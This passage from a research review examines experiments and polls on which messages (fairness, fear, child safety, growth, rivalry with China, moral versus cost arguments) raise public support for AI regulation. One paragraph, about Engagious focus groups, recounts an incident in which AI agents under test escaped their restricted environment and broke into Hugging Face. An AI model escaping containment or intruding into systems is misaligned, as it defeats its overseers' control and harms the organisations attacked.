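*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) was a much larger study and came closer to answering the question. It included three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either AI's present harms (such as bias in decision-making), its threats to humanity's existence, or its benefits. A control group saw none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines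 in the manner of the *New York Times*.

The experiments tested a complaint common among people who work on bias, that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that are already happening, and found no consistent evidence for it. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and of its capacity to cause present harms by 0.18. In the second, they lowered the expected impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. The overall pattern is what one would expect if extinction headlines mainly appeal to security, which lies at right angles to universalism on Schwartz's circle and so should not suppress concern about unfair treatment.

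The group that read about present harms is the important one for the question of support. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and gave them the chance to sign it. In the second, they added questions about support for AI governance and policies. The published article has no estimates for any of these outcomes. If the 3,000 people in the second experiment were split into four equal groups, the study could detect an effect of about 0.14, roughly half the smallest effect the FrameWorks Institute could reliably find. Hoes and Gilardi's replication data are public, so someone may be able to calculate the missing estimates without a new survey.

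The headlines would still be an imperfect test of fairness because they mix biased decisions, which are mainly an issue of equal treatment, with other present harms such as deepfake pornography, which is mainly an issue of privacy and abuse. Any of these concerns could explain a rise in support after people read the headlines.

### Fear, hope and the difference between tone and value

The FrameWorks Institute recommends telling people that AI lacks human awareness or consciousness. In its interviews and focus groups, this message reassured people who had thought AI might take over, and they began to talk about AI as something humans can control. But if people want regulation partly because they are afraid, reassuring them could reduce their support for it.

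A master's student at Oxford tested the effect of fear in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. All but a control group read one of three articles about how future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Nine per cent of those who read the fearful article rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles significantly raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, similar to the one that approves medicines, compared with the control group. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not significant, so the experiment does not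 show that hope works better than fear. With about 300 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more.

Readers who felt more fear were more likely to support the agency. The hopeful article caused less fear, but it seemed to make up for this because its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. In contrast, support for a six-month pause in some AI development rose most among readers of the fearful article and was lower among readers who felt hopeful. These explanations are less certain than the comparisons between groups because the student randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings. Someone who already favours regulation may report more fear and more faith in regulation whichever article they read.

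Confidence that a rule will work is easy to confuse with a value. An article about successful safety efforts may persuade a reader by improving her opinion of the agency, without changing how much she cares about protecting people.

All three articles were about survival, which is mainly an appeal to security, so the experiment varied the tone and kept the value roughly constant. The FrameWorks Institute did the opposite with its fairness, rights and justice messages, which had much the same tone. To separate the two influences, a single study would have to vary both, for example with four messages in favour of testing AI systems:

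| | Alarming | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| **Fairness** | Faulty hiring software is shutting good applicants out of work, and no one checks it. | Testing can catch faulty hiring software before it shuts good applicants out. |
| **Prosperity** | Faulty trading software could wipe out your savings, and no one checks it. | Testing can catch faulty trading software before it costs you your savings. |

Suppose an appeal to either fairness or prosperity raises support by two points, and an alarming tone adds another three. A researcher who compared only the alarming fairness message with the hopeful prosperity message would find gains of five and two points, and would wrongly attribute the difference to fairness. Comparing messages with the same tone avoids this mistake. The hopeful messages also contain the claim that testing works, so the researcher should ask readers whether they believe it.

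*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which also ranks six themes for AI messages, argues that talking directly about existential risk will not build the public movement that regulation needs. The Oxford results count somewhat against this, since all three articles raised support for an agency. The fearful and hopeful articles also made people more likely to say they would read or talk about the risks, but those effects were fairly small, and saying you will do these things is much easier than joining a campaign.

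### Stories about one person

Care may respond more to a particular victim than to a principle. In the study described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. Every story raised concern, and stories about an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than stories that described harm to groups of people. The researchers attribute the difference to vividness, because once they took into account how vivid readers found each story, the type of victim no longer made a significant difference. (One caption in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* has it the other way round, with individual victims *less* vivid, which looks like a labelling mistake.)

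Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as a high risk support regulation more, but they did not test whether changing people's view of the risk changes their support. Suppose it does, and that each standard deviation of extra concern adds 0.3 standard deviations of support. A story that raises concern by 0.2 standard deviations would then raise support by 0.06 standard deviations, and a study would need about 4,400 people per group to detect that effect. A story could therefore make people noticeably more worried but raise support for a rule by too little for most surveys to detect.

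Real events can have a similar effect. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a research consultancy held in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. In the first round, warnings from the heads of AI companies did little to persuade conservatives that AI could cause a catastrophe. For the second round, the consultants replaced the warnings with an account of a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many participants were horrified and now found the risk plausible.

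The incident made participants more worried about a catastrophe, but those in the first round had supported the six proposed policies, including government testing and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they feared one. Focus groups are also small, and these had no control group, so they can suggest what to test but can't show how much a message changes support.

### Children and human dignity

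Engagious also tested the claim that AI makes people dumber. It did not impress participants, because those who used AI did not think it was making them dumber. Participants worried much more about AI's effect on children's education and development. In the second round, the claim that AI is "dehumanizing" did much better, and slightly better with liberals than with conservatives. This claim is the closest of these messages to an appeal to dignity. The consultants' recommended script mentions harm to children and dehumanization near the start, but alongside jobs, privacy and data centers, so reactions to the whole script can't be attributed to the appeal to care.

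Appeals to child safety have little room to raise support because it is already high. In *Proceed with Caution*, a survey by the centrist think tank Third Way, 83% of voters supported safety standards for chatbots that children use. A campaigner might do better to use child safety to make AI a higher priority for voters, or to build support for a less popular rule.

Polls can also make appeals to care look more persuasive than they are. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports that 86% of voters preferred an approach focused on protecting children and teenagers from online dangers, while 7% preferred one that generally avoids regulation in pursuit of growth and innovation. The first option offers an appealing goal without mentioning regulation or its costs, while the second pairs growth with a lack of regulation.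 Someone who wants both safe children and a growing economy can easily choose the first, so the result reveals little about whether a child-safety argument would change their mind about a particular law.

People can care about children's safety without wanting government rules. When Third Way asked who should be primarily responsible for children's safety with technology, 60% of fathers chose parents. Mothers were divided, with 44% choosing parents and 48% the government. A message that only reminds fathers how much they care about their children could strengthen their belief that parents should be responsible. To win their support for a rule, it would probably also have to persuade them that parents can't keep children safe alone, for example because no parent can test how a chatbot will behave in a long private conversation.

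## Do appeals to economic gain and national advantage raise or lower it?

People who appeal to economic gain or national advantage in debates about AI may support or oppose rules, whereas those who appeal to care and fairness usually support them. For example, a union can demand limits on AI to protect its members' wages, while a software company opposes the same limits to protect its profits.

People often cite rivalry with China as an argument against AI regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the AI race in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him and argues that American officials and AI companies routinely use the race as a reason to give up regulation at home. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives other examples,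 including an essay in which the investor Marc Andreessen argued against AI safety regulation and called a Chinese victory AI's greatest risk.

An experiment that finds an "economic" message lowering support may therefore have found only that people respond to arguments against rules. The main arguments sort by value and direction like this:

| Value | As a reason for rules | As a reason against rules |
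|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Rules protect wages, and tested products sell better | Rules cost money and slow growth |
| National dominance | Limits on chip exports keep rivals behind | Limits at home let China take the lead |
| Security | Tests stop dangerous systems reaching the public or an enemy | A country that restrains itself is exposed to one that doesn't |
| Care for nature | AI uses as much electricity as a small country | AI cuts the energy that buildings waste |

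The table includes the last row because one of the experiments below used both arguments in that row, though neither is about economic gain or national advantage.

### Growth and job loss

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of a growth message. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a short statement by a fictitious politician, and a control group read nothing. In the growth version, the politician said automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised policies to keep the country at the cutting edge. In the job-loss version, he predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers and ensure a fair transition. In a mixed version, he called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy.

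The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether respondents would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows the differences from the control group in percentage points.

| Statement | Politicians should intervene (control: 64%) | Would sign a petition (control: 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Mixed | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Job loss | +6.7 | No significant change |

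The growth and job-loss statements are both economic, but they have opposite effects. Averaging them would suggest that economic messages raise demand for intervention by about two points, which is true of neither statement. The mixed statement's effect is close to the sum of the other two (6.7 − 2.6 = 4.1). That may be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if people took in both arguments and gave more weight to the worry about jobs.

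The growth statement had a small effect, about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for the job-loss statement. Reliably detecting an effect that small takes well over 5,000 people per group, and this study had roughly 3,000. The growth statement probably lowered demand for intervention (p = 0.033), but the true drop could easily be smaller than 2.6 points.

It is also unclear what respondents meant by saying that politicians should intervene. Someone who liked the growth statement might want politicians to subsidise AI. Battiston and colleagues therefore also let respondents select any number of nine policies. They combined two of these, stronger regulation of AI and social media and the break-up of big technology companies, into one measure, which is the study's closest measure of support for AI oversight. All three statements, including the growth statement, slightly raised support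 on this measure, although the results were of borderline statistical significance. One possible reason is that reading anything about AI makes people think that someone ought to oversee it.

The growth statement did clearly raise support for tax credits and subsidies for innovation, by 3.3 points. People may see no contradiction between promoting a technology and regulating it.

Much of the growth statement's effect seems to have come from people believing its claim. The drop in demand for intervention came entirely from people who had expected AI to be bad for jobs. If the statement had worked only by making everyone think about prosperity, there would be no obvious reason why demand didn't also fall among the optimists. In the weighted sum, the pessimists seem to have changed *v*, their evaluation of what AI will do to the economy, and perhaps also *w*, the weight they gave it.

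The job-loss statement made people more likely to want intervention but no more likely to say they would sign a petition. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only around 3% did. Of the signatures, 52% went to the mixed petition, 36% to the pessimistic one and 12% to the optimistic one, though the researchers could not link signatures to the statements people had read.

None of the effects on policy views seems to have lasted. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention (p = 0.80). The election of Donald Trump and the collapse of the German government, which both happened between the surveys, may have contributed. But respondents had also probably read the statements more closely than they would read a leaflet, because they could not continue the first survey until they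 had correctly answered questions about them.

Bolder promises may do worse. In its 2026 focus groups, Engagious also tested a script against AI safety rules, which promised rapid gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of its claims and rejected the idea that AI would solve its own energy problem or serve as an endlessly patient tutor for children. However, Engagious was looking for a message in favour of safety rules and may not have written the strongest case against them.

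### One's own job or other people's

People who want AI regulated after reading about job losses may fear for their own salaries, or they may worry about other workers or the country as a whole. Political scientists call the second kind of concern "sociotropic".

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, designed a survey experiment to distinguish self-interest from concern for workers in general. Some people read news about how technology will affect routine, repetitive work, others read about its effects on white-collar, cognitive work, and a placebo group read neither. Both stories should raise support for regulation if people care about workers in general, but the story about their own type of job should raise it more if they care mostly about themselves.

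On average, people responded only modestly to either story. Those who knew more about technology responded strongly to the stories about AI, in the way Heinrich and Witko had predicted. This suggests that appeals to self-interest work on people who can see how AI might do their job. But the researchers did not randomly assign knowledge of technology. People who have it are also likely to be better educated and to work at a desk, so something else about them may explain the strong response.

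Another experiment, by Anelli and colleagues, gave workers some of that knowledge. According to Battiston and colleagues, the workers watched a video of an AI language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. They could see that AI concerned them without knowing how it works. The videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

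In Battiston's own results, by contrast, the statements changed how many people wanted politicians to intervene without making people feel that their own jobs were at greater risk. If anything, people who had read a statement became slightly more optimistic about their own prospects. General statements about AI and jobs seem to affect support for intervention mainly through concern for the economy or for other people. Similarly, in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, support for regulation rose with age, education, income and knowledge of AI but did not vary by occupation.

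The effect of "AI can do your job" therefore seems to depend on whether people believe it. "AI will cost the country millions of jobs" may appeal to benevolence instead, in which case some of the 6.7-point gain should be counted as an effect of care. It may also raise a more self-interested worry, such as higher taxes to pay for the unemployed. The politician's promise of a fair transition makes that statement's effect even harder to assign to one value.

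According to Battiston and colleagues, earlier research by Borwein and others found that candidates' promises to protect workers win less support when the threat is automation or AI than when it is offshoring or immigration. Comparing job loss with other worries about AI requires studies that rank several messages together.

### Promised benefits that aren't economic

If growth messages lower support for rules at all, the reason may be that they appeal to wealth or that they promise AI will do good. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) offers a way to test which, because the benefit it described was environmental. Care for nature belongs to universalism, which is on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle of values from wealth and status.

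In their experiment, 2,142 Americans read a text about AI's environmental benefits, a text about its environmental costs, or nothing. The positive text said AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon electricity. The negative text said adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each text came in two versions, one citing a scientist and the other a news article, but the source made little difference.

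Respondents then rated, from −100 to 100, whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation. The control group averaged 42. The negative text raised the average by 5.4 points, and the positive text lowered it by 4.2.

The claim in the paper's abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation is too strong. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction and so reaches significance more easily. Even so, the effect of the positive text missed the usual threshold (p = 0.069, or 0.138 with an ordinary two-sided test). The effect of the negative text passed the one-sided test (p = 0.027) but narrowly missed the two-sided one (p = 0.053). With about 430 people in the control group and 860 for each kind of text, the study could reliably detect only shifts of about 8 points or more, so it doesn't rule out a real drop of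 4 points. It does show that the two texts had different effects. Support was almost 10 points higher after the negative text than after the positive one, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Each text changed people's beliefs roughly five times as much as it changed their support for regulation. On a similar 200-point scale, the positive text made people 20.5 points more hopeful about AI's effect on the environment, and the negative text made them 29.4 points less hopeful. A campaigner who measured only beliefs would greatly overestimate how much either text changes support for regulation.

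The positive text had a much larger effect on a different policy, raising support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling systems by 15.4 points. That is partly because the text was about energy use in buildings and so made the case for this subsidy. But the pattern resembles Battiston's, where the growth statement clearly raised support for innovation subsidies and had no such clear effect on support for regulation. Promising economic or environmental benefits from AI seems better at winning support for promoting AI than at turning people against regulation.

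Lundgren and Tallberg's results fit this too. Although people in their survey preferred rules meant for safety, they rated rules meant for innovation above the midpoint of the scale. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in India and China may value technology-driven growth more. A prosperity message might therefore affect support for safety rules more in those countries, though nobody seems to have tested this.

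### The race with China

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early experiment on the race, which appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a report by a research centre then based at the University of Oxford. GovAI (2019) used a YouGov sample of 2,000 American adults, with about 500 in each group. Three groups read a short news article:

- **Nationalist:** the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior official of the National Security Council.
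- **War risk:** an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity:** an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the country should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made an arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

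Only the war-risk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment (by 27%, according to GovAI). The nationalist article did not significantly increase support for investment or reduce support for cooperation, and the common-humanity article changed neither.

The experiment does not show that nationalism fails to persuade. All four groups first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning, so even the control group had already heard much of the nationalist message. With 500 people per group, the experiment could also reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or larger. The difference between the other two articles is also hard to interpret, because both warned of war but quoted different people. Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking, the appeal to humanity may have softened the warning, or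 the difference may be due to chance.

Among Americans at the time, agreement with one policy was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (a correlation of −0.05), and 29% of those who favoured cooperation also wanted more military investment. People did not see the two as alternatives, which makes it less likely that praising American strength would by itself turn them against common safety standards.

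The experiment is more than seven years old and did not cover rules for American companies. No later experiment seems to have tested how messages about the race, whether for or against regulation, affect public support for a domestic AI rule. The field experiment on state legislators did include a competition message, but legislators may respond differently from the public. More recent evidence on the public comes mostly from polls.

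Polls suggest that the argument for winning the AI race appeals to many Americans, but not a majority. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 43% of 3,488 adults called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and another 34% called it somewhat important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% to 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* interprets its results as a sign that Americans care strongly about keeping an edge over China. But it notes that the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became the most downloaded in the United States soon after its release in January 2025, which suggests that wanting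 the United States to lead doesn't stop people from using Chinese AI.

Another difficulty with appeals to *stay* ahead is that many people think the United States is already behind. In the Pew survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, only 12% said the United States was, and a third were not sure. A message about the race may therefore cause many listeners more alarm than pride.

When pollsters make people choose between regulating AI and staying ahead in a technology race, people usually favour regulation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey in which most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead as a result. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. In 2024, TIME reported that a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing ahead without domestic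 rules. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that more people supported AI safeguards than believed America must lead China in technology. The sponsor of that poll was a coalition of creative organisations whose members stand to lose work to AI.

In these polls, a majority still supports rules after hearing the argument about China. But every respondent heard the argument, so the polls can't show how much it reduces support. A pollster could easily measure this by asking half the sample the same question without mentioning China. If 70% of that half wanted stricter rules and only 58% of the other half did, the argument would have lowered support by 12 percentage points, even though a majority still favored stricter rules.

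### Winning the race or staying safe from China

Much of the confusion about the AI race comes from treating the wish to dominate and the fear of being attacked as one motive. The values behind them, power and security, are adjacent on Schwartz's circle of values, so a message about China will often appeal to both. Many policies also serve both. For example, people who want China to stay behind and people who fear what it would do with AI chips can both support stronger limits on exporting them.

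Other policies separate people who want American dominance from people who mainly fear China. One example is a binding agreement under which both countries limit dangerous AI. People who want dominance should oppose it even if China could be trusted to comply, because it would restrict the United States' freedom to pull ahead. People who mainly fear China should welcome it, as long as inspectors could verify compliance.

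Domestic testing falls somewhere in between. People who want dominance see it as a delay, while people who care about security may see it either as a way to find out whether foreign hackers could steal or misuse an American system or as a burden that China will not share.

In focus groups, Engagious found that the prospect of a rival such as China obtaining AI chips and using them against the United States troubled conservatives more than liberals. Some conservative men feared that if their country regulated itself, nothing would bind China to do the same. Most of these men still supported a binding international agreement, though Cruz and Andreessen might expect them to oppose AI rules. Their support is what one would predict if they feared China more than they wanted to beat it. A few focus groups can't establish how common this is, and two hours of discussing AI risk may lead participants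 to favour agreements for other reasons.

The cooperation question in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment also involved trading national advantage for safety, and on average people leaned slightly towards doing so. Lundgren and Tallberg found Americans more hesitant in 2025, with no clear preference between national and international regulation. People in five of the other six countries preferred international rules, while those in China preferred national ones.

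Researchers could test this directly by giving one group a message about American leadership and another a message about protection from foreign attack, with equally strong facts about China in both. They would then ask both groups whether they support limits on chip exports, domestic AI testing and a binding agreement. If the two motives differ, the messages should have similar effects on support for export limits but opposite effects on support for the agreement. A survey that covered only export limits would miss this difference, and campaigners might wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter which message they use.

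## What happens when moral and economic arguments compete?

Few studies have directly compared moral and economic arguments. The closest, *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022), tried to turn Americans against two technologies with an argument about either harm or cost. The two arguments were about equally persuasive, but the harm argument led people to see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong, while the cost argument led them to see it less that way.

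### Harm against cost

In the first experiment, 2,151 people read a neutral description of a crime-surveillance technology. They rated their support for it and their "moral conviction", meaning how closely they connected their position with their core moral beliefs. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to read one of four texts. The control group read the same description again. The other three groups read it with a factual example and some drawbacks added, which concerned either harm and misuse, intrusion and lost freedom, or high costs and inefficiency. Everyone then rated their support and moral conviction again.

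The second experiment, with 1,590 people, had the same design but was about hiring algorithms, which companies use to choose between job applicants. It used one moral text, which combined harm and bias, and one cost text. In the third experiment, 1,015 people read one of these hiring texts or a neutral description and answered questions only afterwards. The table shows differences from the control group in standard deviations.

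| Experiment | Text | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Surveillance | Harm | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| 1. Surveillance | Liberty | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| 1. Surveillance | Cost | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| 2. Hiring | Harm and bias | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| 2. Hiring | Cost | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3. Hiring | Harm and bias | −0.78 | +0.55 |
| 3. Hiring | Cost | −0.67 | −0.20 |

All of these effects are statistically significant except the fall in moral conviction after the surveillance cost text (p = 0.08).

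The effects on support are very large for a short text. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, 0.44 standard deviations would be 22 percentage points. But people read only one side of the argument and answered straight away, and few would have had settled views on these technologies. The hiring texts also had much larger effects in the third experiment than in the second, perhaps because people in the second, who had stated their opinion a week earlier, wanted to be consistent.

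The first two experiments rule out a gap of much more than 0.1 standard deviations between the moral and cost texts. In the third, the moral text did better by 0.11, but that could easily be chance.

The results for moral conviction are harder to interpret. The key words in the moral hiring text included "immoral", so readers may have just repeated the idea when next asked about their moral beliefs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the surveillance text about harm, whose key words were "harm", "misuse" and "damage", had a similar effect. Emotion may also have contributed, since the moral hiring text made people angrier and more disgusted than the control text, while the cost text did neither. The experiments therefore don't show whether moral conviction rose because of the values in the text or because of its more upsetting tone.

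In the third experiment, the researchers also asked how certain people were of their position and how important it was to them. The moral text increased both. The cost text made people more certain (by 0.20) and their positions more extreme (by 0.44), but no more likely to consider the issue important. If this applies to AI rules, moral arguments may also make the issue matter more to people, which a poll that measures only support could miss. However, participants rated only how much their own position on hiring algorithms mattered to them, and did not compare it with issues such as the cost of living.

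### Willingness to compromise

The third experiment also tested whether moral arguments make people less willing to compromise. Participants first rated two candidates for mayor who shared their view of the hiring algorithm. One would vote against any proposal that didn't fit this view, while the other would make concessions in return for gains on other issues. Participants then rated two managers who differed in the same way.

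Finally, they played a bargaining game for real money. The researchers told them that their partner held the opposite view of the algorithm. Each player picked one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none, and they made a deal only if both picked the same one. Policies closer to the partner's view gave the partner a larger share of the money, so that share measured willingness to compromise.

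Readers of the moral text supported the uncompromising candidate more than the control group did (by 0.22 standard deviations) and more than readers of the cost text (by 0.16). In the game, they offered their partner less than the control group did (by 0.16). They were also less willing than readers of the cost text to work with the flexible manager (by 0.25). Several other comparisons were not significant, and some of the significant ones only just passed the threshold. Still, on all five measures, readers of the moral text were less inclined to compromise than readers of the cost text.

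The moral argument seems to make people slightly less willing to compromise. Kodapanakkal and colleagues had also predicted that the cost text would make people more willing to compromise than those in the control group, but it did not do so on any measure.

This could matter for a bill on AI testing, since legislators often have to weaken a bill to pass it, for example by exempting small companies. Voters who see testing as a moral issue may reject the weaker version and punish a legislator who accepts it. Stubborn supporters can also be useful, because they make it politically risky for a sponsor to bargain away the parts that matter. Kodapanakkal and colleagues point out that people with strong moral convictions also participate more in politics.

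### Is an argument about cost an appeal to self-enhancement?

The cost text was a weak test of self-enhancement because it did not promise readers wealth or status. In the hiring experiments, the money at stake belonged mostly to companies, so few readers could have expected to gain by saving it. The text may have persuaded them just by making the technology look like a bad product. In the weighted sum, that lowers the technology's usefulness score *v* without increasing the weight *w* on wealth. In the surveillance experiment, readers who objected to wasting public money could have been thinking of other taxpayers or of better uses for the funds.

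The moral texts fit Schwartz's circle of values better, though imperfectly. Harm and bias belong to self-transcendence, but liberty belongs to self-direction, which is part of openness to change. The experiments therefore compare moral objections with practical ones, and do not show how an appeal to care would compare with a promise of prosperity.

They also measured support for a technology rather than for a rule, which may make the cost argument look more persuasive than it would be for oversight. If a hiring algorithm wastes a company's money, the company has a good reason to stop using it, and no law is needed. If the algorithm is biased, the company may not notice or care, because the harm falls on rejected applicants. Reading about bias therefore gives people a reason to want independent testing that reading about waste does not. The two texts could turn people against hiring algorithms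 equally and still differ a lot in how much they raise support for oversight. Researchers could check this by adding one question about a testing law to the same experiment.

### Which message do people pick?

Campaigners often compare messages by asking people to choose between them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a forced-choice ranking (MaxDiff) that the Seismic Foundation and its partners ran with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each message appeared about 3,500 times in total.

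Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People were more likely to reject than choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk did worst. The claim in the abstract that existential risk came last "across all demographics" is too strong, because it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

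A ranking like this does not show whether any message changes support for a rule. The scores are relative, so the 18 messages would be ranked from first to last whether all of them persuade people or none do. People may also pick a message because it expresses what they already think. Suppose most people have already taken AI's threat to jobs into account, but few have considered extinction as a reason for testing. Another message about jobs might then raise support for testing by only one point, and a message about extinction by three. The jobs message could still easily rank first.

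There is some evidence that people's concern about an AI risk can differ from their support for political action on it. In the Oxford student's experiment, articles about AI catastrophe raised support for a federal agency, although existential risk came last in the Seismic ranking. In the Seismic project's focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Similarly, Battiston and colleagues found that a statement about job loss raised demand for intervention but not willingness to sign a petition.

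The ranking also can't show whether appeals to self-transcendence are more compelling than appeals to self-enhancement. None of the six themes was economic growth, profit or national leadership, and messages about jobs are hard to place on Schwartz's circle. Children and inequality both belong to self-transcendence, yet messages about children did well and messages about inequality did poorly. Benevolence, which concerns people close to us, may be more compelling than universalism, which concerns everyone. But each theme had only three messages, so the difference could equally be due to wording. For example, one message about an AI therapist who made someone doubt reality lowered the average for mental health. Without it, people chose the mental health messages as most and least compelling about equally often.

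The ranking comes from people who openly aim to mobilise the public to demand rules that reduce AI risk. They doubt that extinction messages work, and they wrote the ones that came last. The result may still be right, but a fairer test would let advocates of each theme write its messages.

Their strategy is to use public concern about jobs and children to win rules such as testing before release, independent audits and liability, which would also limit catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda. They also admit that the strategy could stall at narrow measures such as age limits for chatbots. This is a real risk because a parent who is persuaded by the message about children may think an age limit solves the problem. The most persuasive message for AI oversight in general may not be the best one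 for a particular rule.

### What happens when people hear both sides?

In all of these studies, people read a message that met no organised reply, whereas real campaigns have opponents. Chong and Druckman, who use the weighted-sum model of attitudes, studied competing messages in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). For one experiment, about a proposal to limit a city's growth, they first identified strong and weak arguments on each side. The strong argument in favour was preserving open space, and the strong argument against was economic costs.

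Each strong argument changed opinions when people heard it alone, but the effects largely cancelled out when people heard both. An argument's strength mattered more than how often it was repeated. Answering a strong argument with a weak one could push some people further towards the strong argument's side.

The hypothetical voter from earlier supports AI testing at +0.5. A fairness message raises her support to +1.5, and a prosperity message lowers it to −0.5. If she hears both and they shift her weights equally, the effects cancel and she returns to +0.5. A researcher who measured her support after both messages would find no change and might conclude that the fairness message had failed. But if she had heard only the prosperity message, she would have opposed testing. To detect this effect, an experiment needs four groups, which read only the fairness message, only the prosperity message,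 both, or neither.

The closest example for AI is the mixed statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, which raised demand for intervention by less than the job-loss statement did. But the mixed statement came from a single politician who admitted uncertainty, and people may react differently to two opponents who each claim to be right.

Moral arguments may have an advantage over economic ones. Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite a study by Luttrell and others in which practical arguments about economics and feasibility persuaded people whose attitudes had little moral basis, but not people whose attitudes were strongly moral. If a fairness message gives support for AI testing a moral basis, a later warning about compliance costs may have less effect. Moral arguments would then be more useful in a debate than they appear in a survey that presents only one side. But opponents can also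 make moral arguments, for example that slower AI development will delay treatments for sick people.

Timing also affects which argument wins. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman presented competing messages some time apart. The later message usually had more influence because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who formed an overall opinion while reading were more likely to keep it than people who tried to recall the arguments later. Similarly, the effects of Battiston and colleagues' statements had disappeared about two months later. Public support won in March may therefore have faded by the time legislators vote in June, especially if opponents advertise in May.

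None of Kodapanakkal's experiments measured how long the effects lasted. Readers of the moral text considered the issue more important, so they may keep their new view for longer. However, both texts made people more certain, so the difference may be small.

### Can anyone predict the winning message?

If appeals to one kind of value were reliably more persuasive, campaigners could choose their messages without testing them. The best evidence on whether such general rules exist comes from election advertising. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, an ad-testing company. About 500,000 people watched either one of 617 campaign ads or an unrelated video, then said how likely they were to vote for each candidate.

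The archive contains every eligible experiment, including those with disappointing results, which is rare in research on persuasion. Some of the researchers worked for Swayable, which benefits if campaigns think testing is worthwhile. But Swayable agreed in advance to let the researchers publish whatever they found.

The table shows the average effect of an ad on a 100-point scale of voting intention, and how much the true effects varied from ad to ad. The 2018 figure of 1.4 comes from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects the 1.5 in the article's text.

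| Elections | Average effect (points) | Standard deviation of true effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
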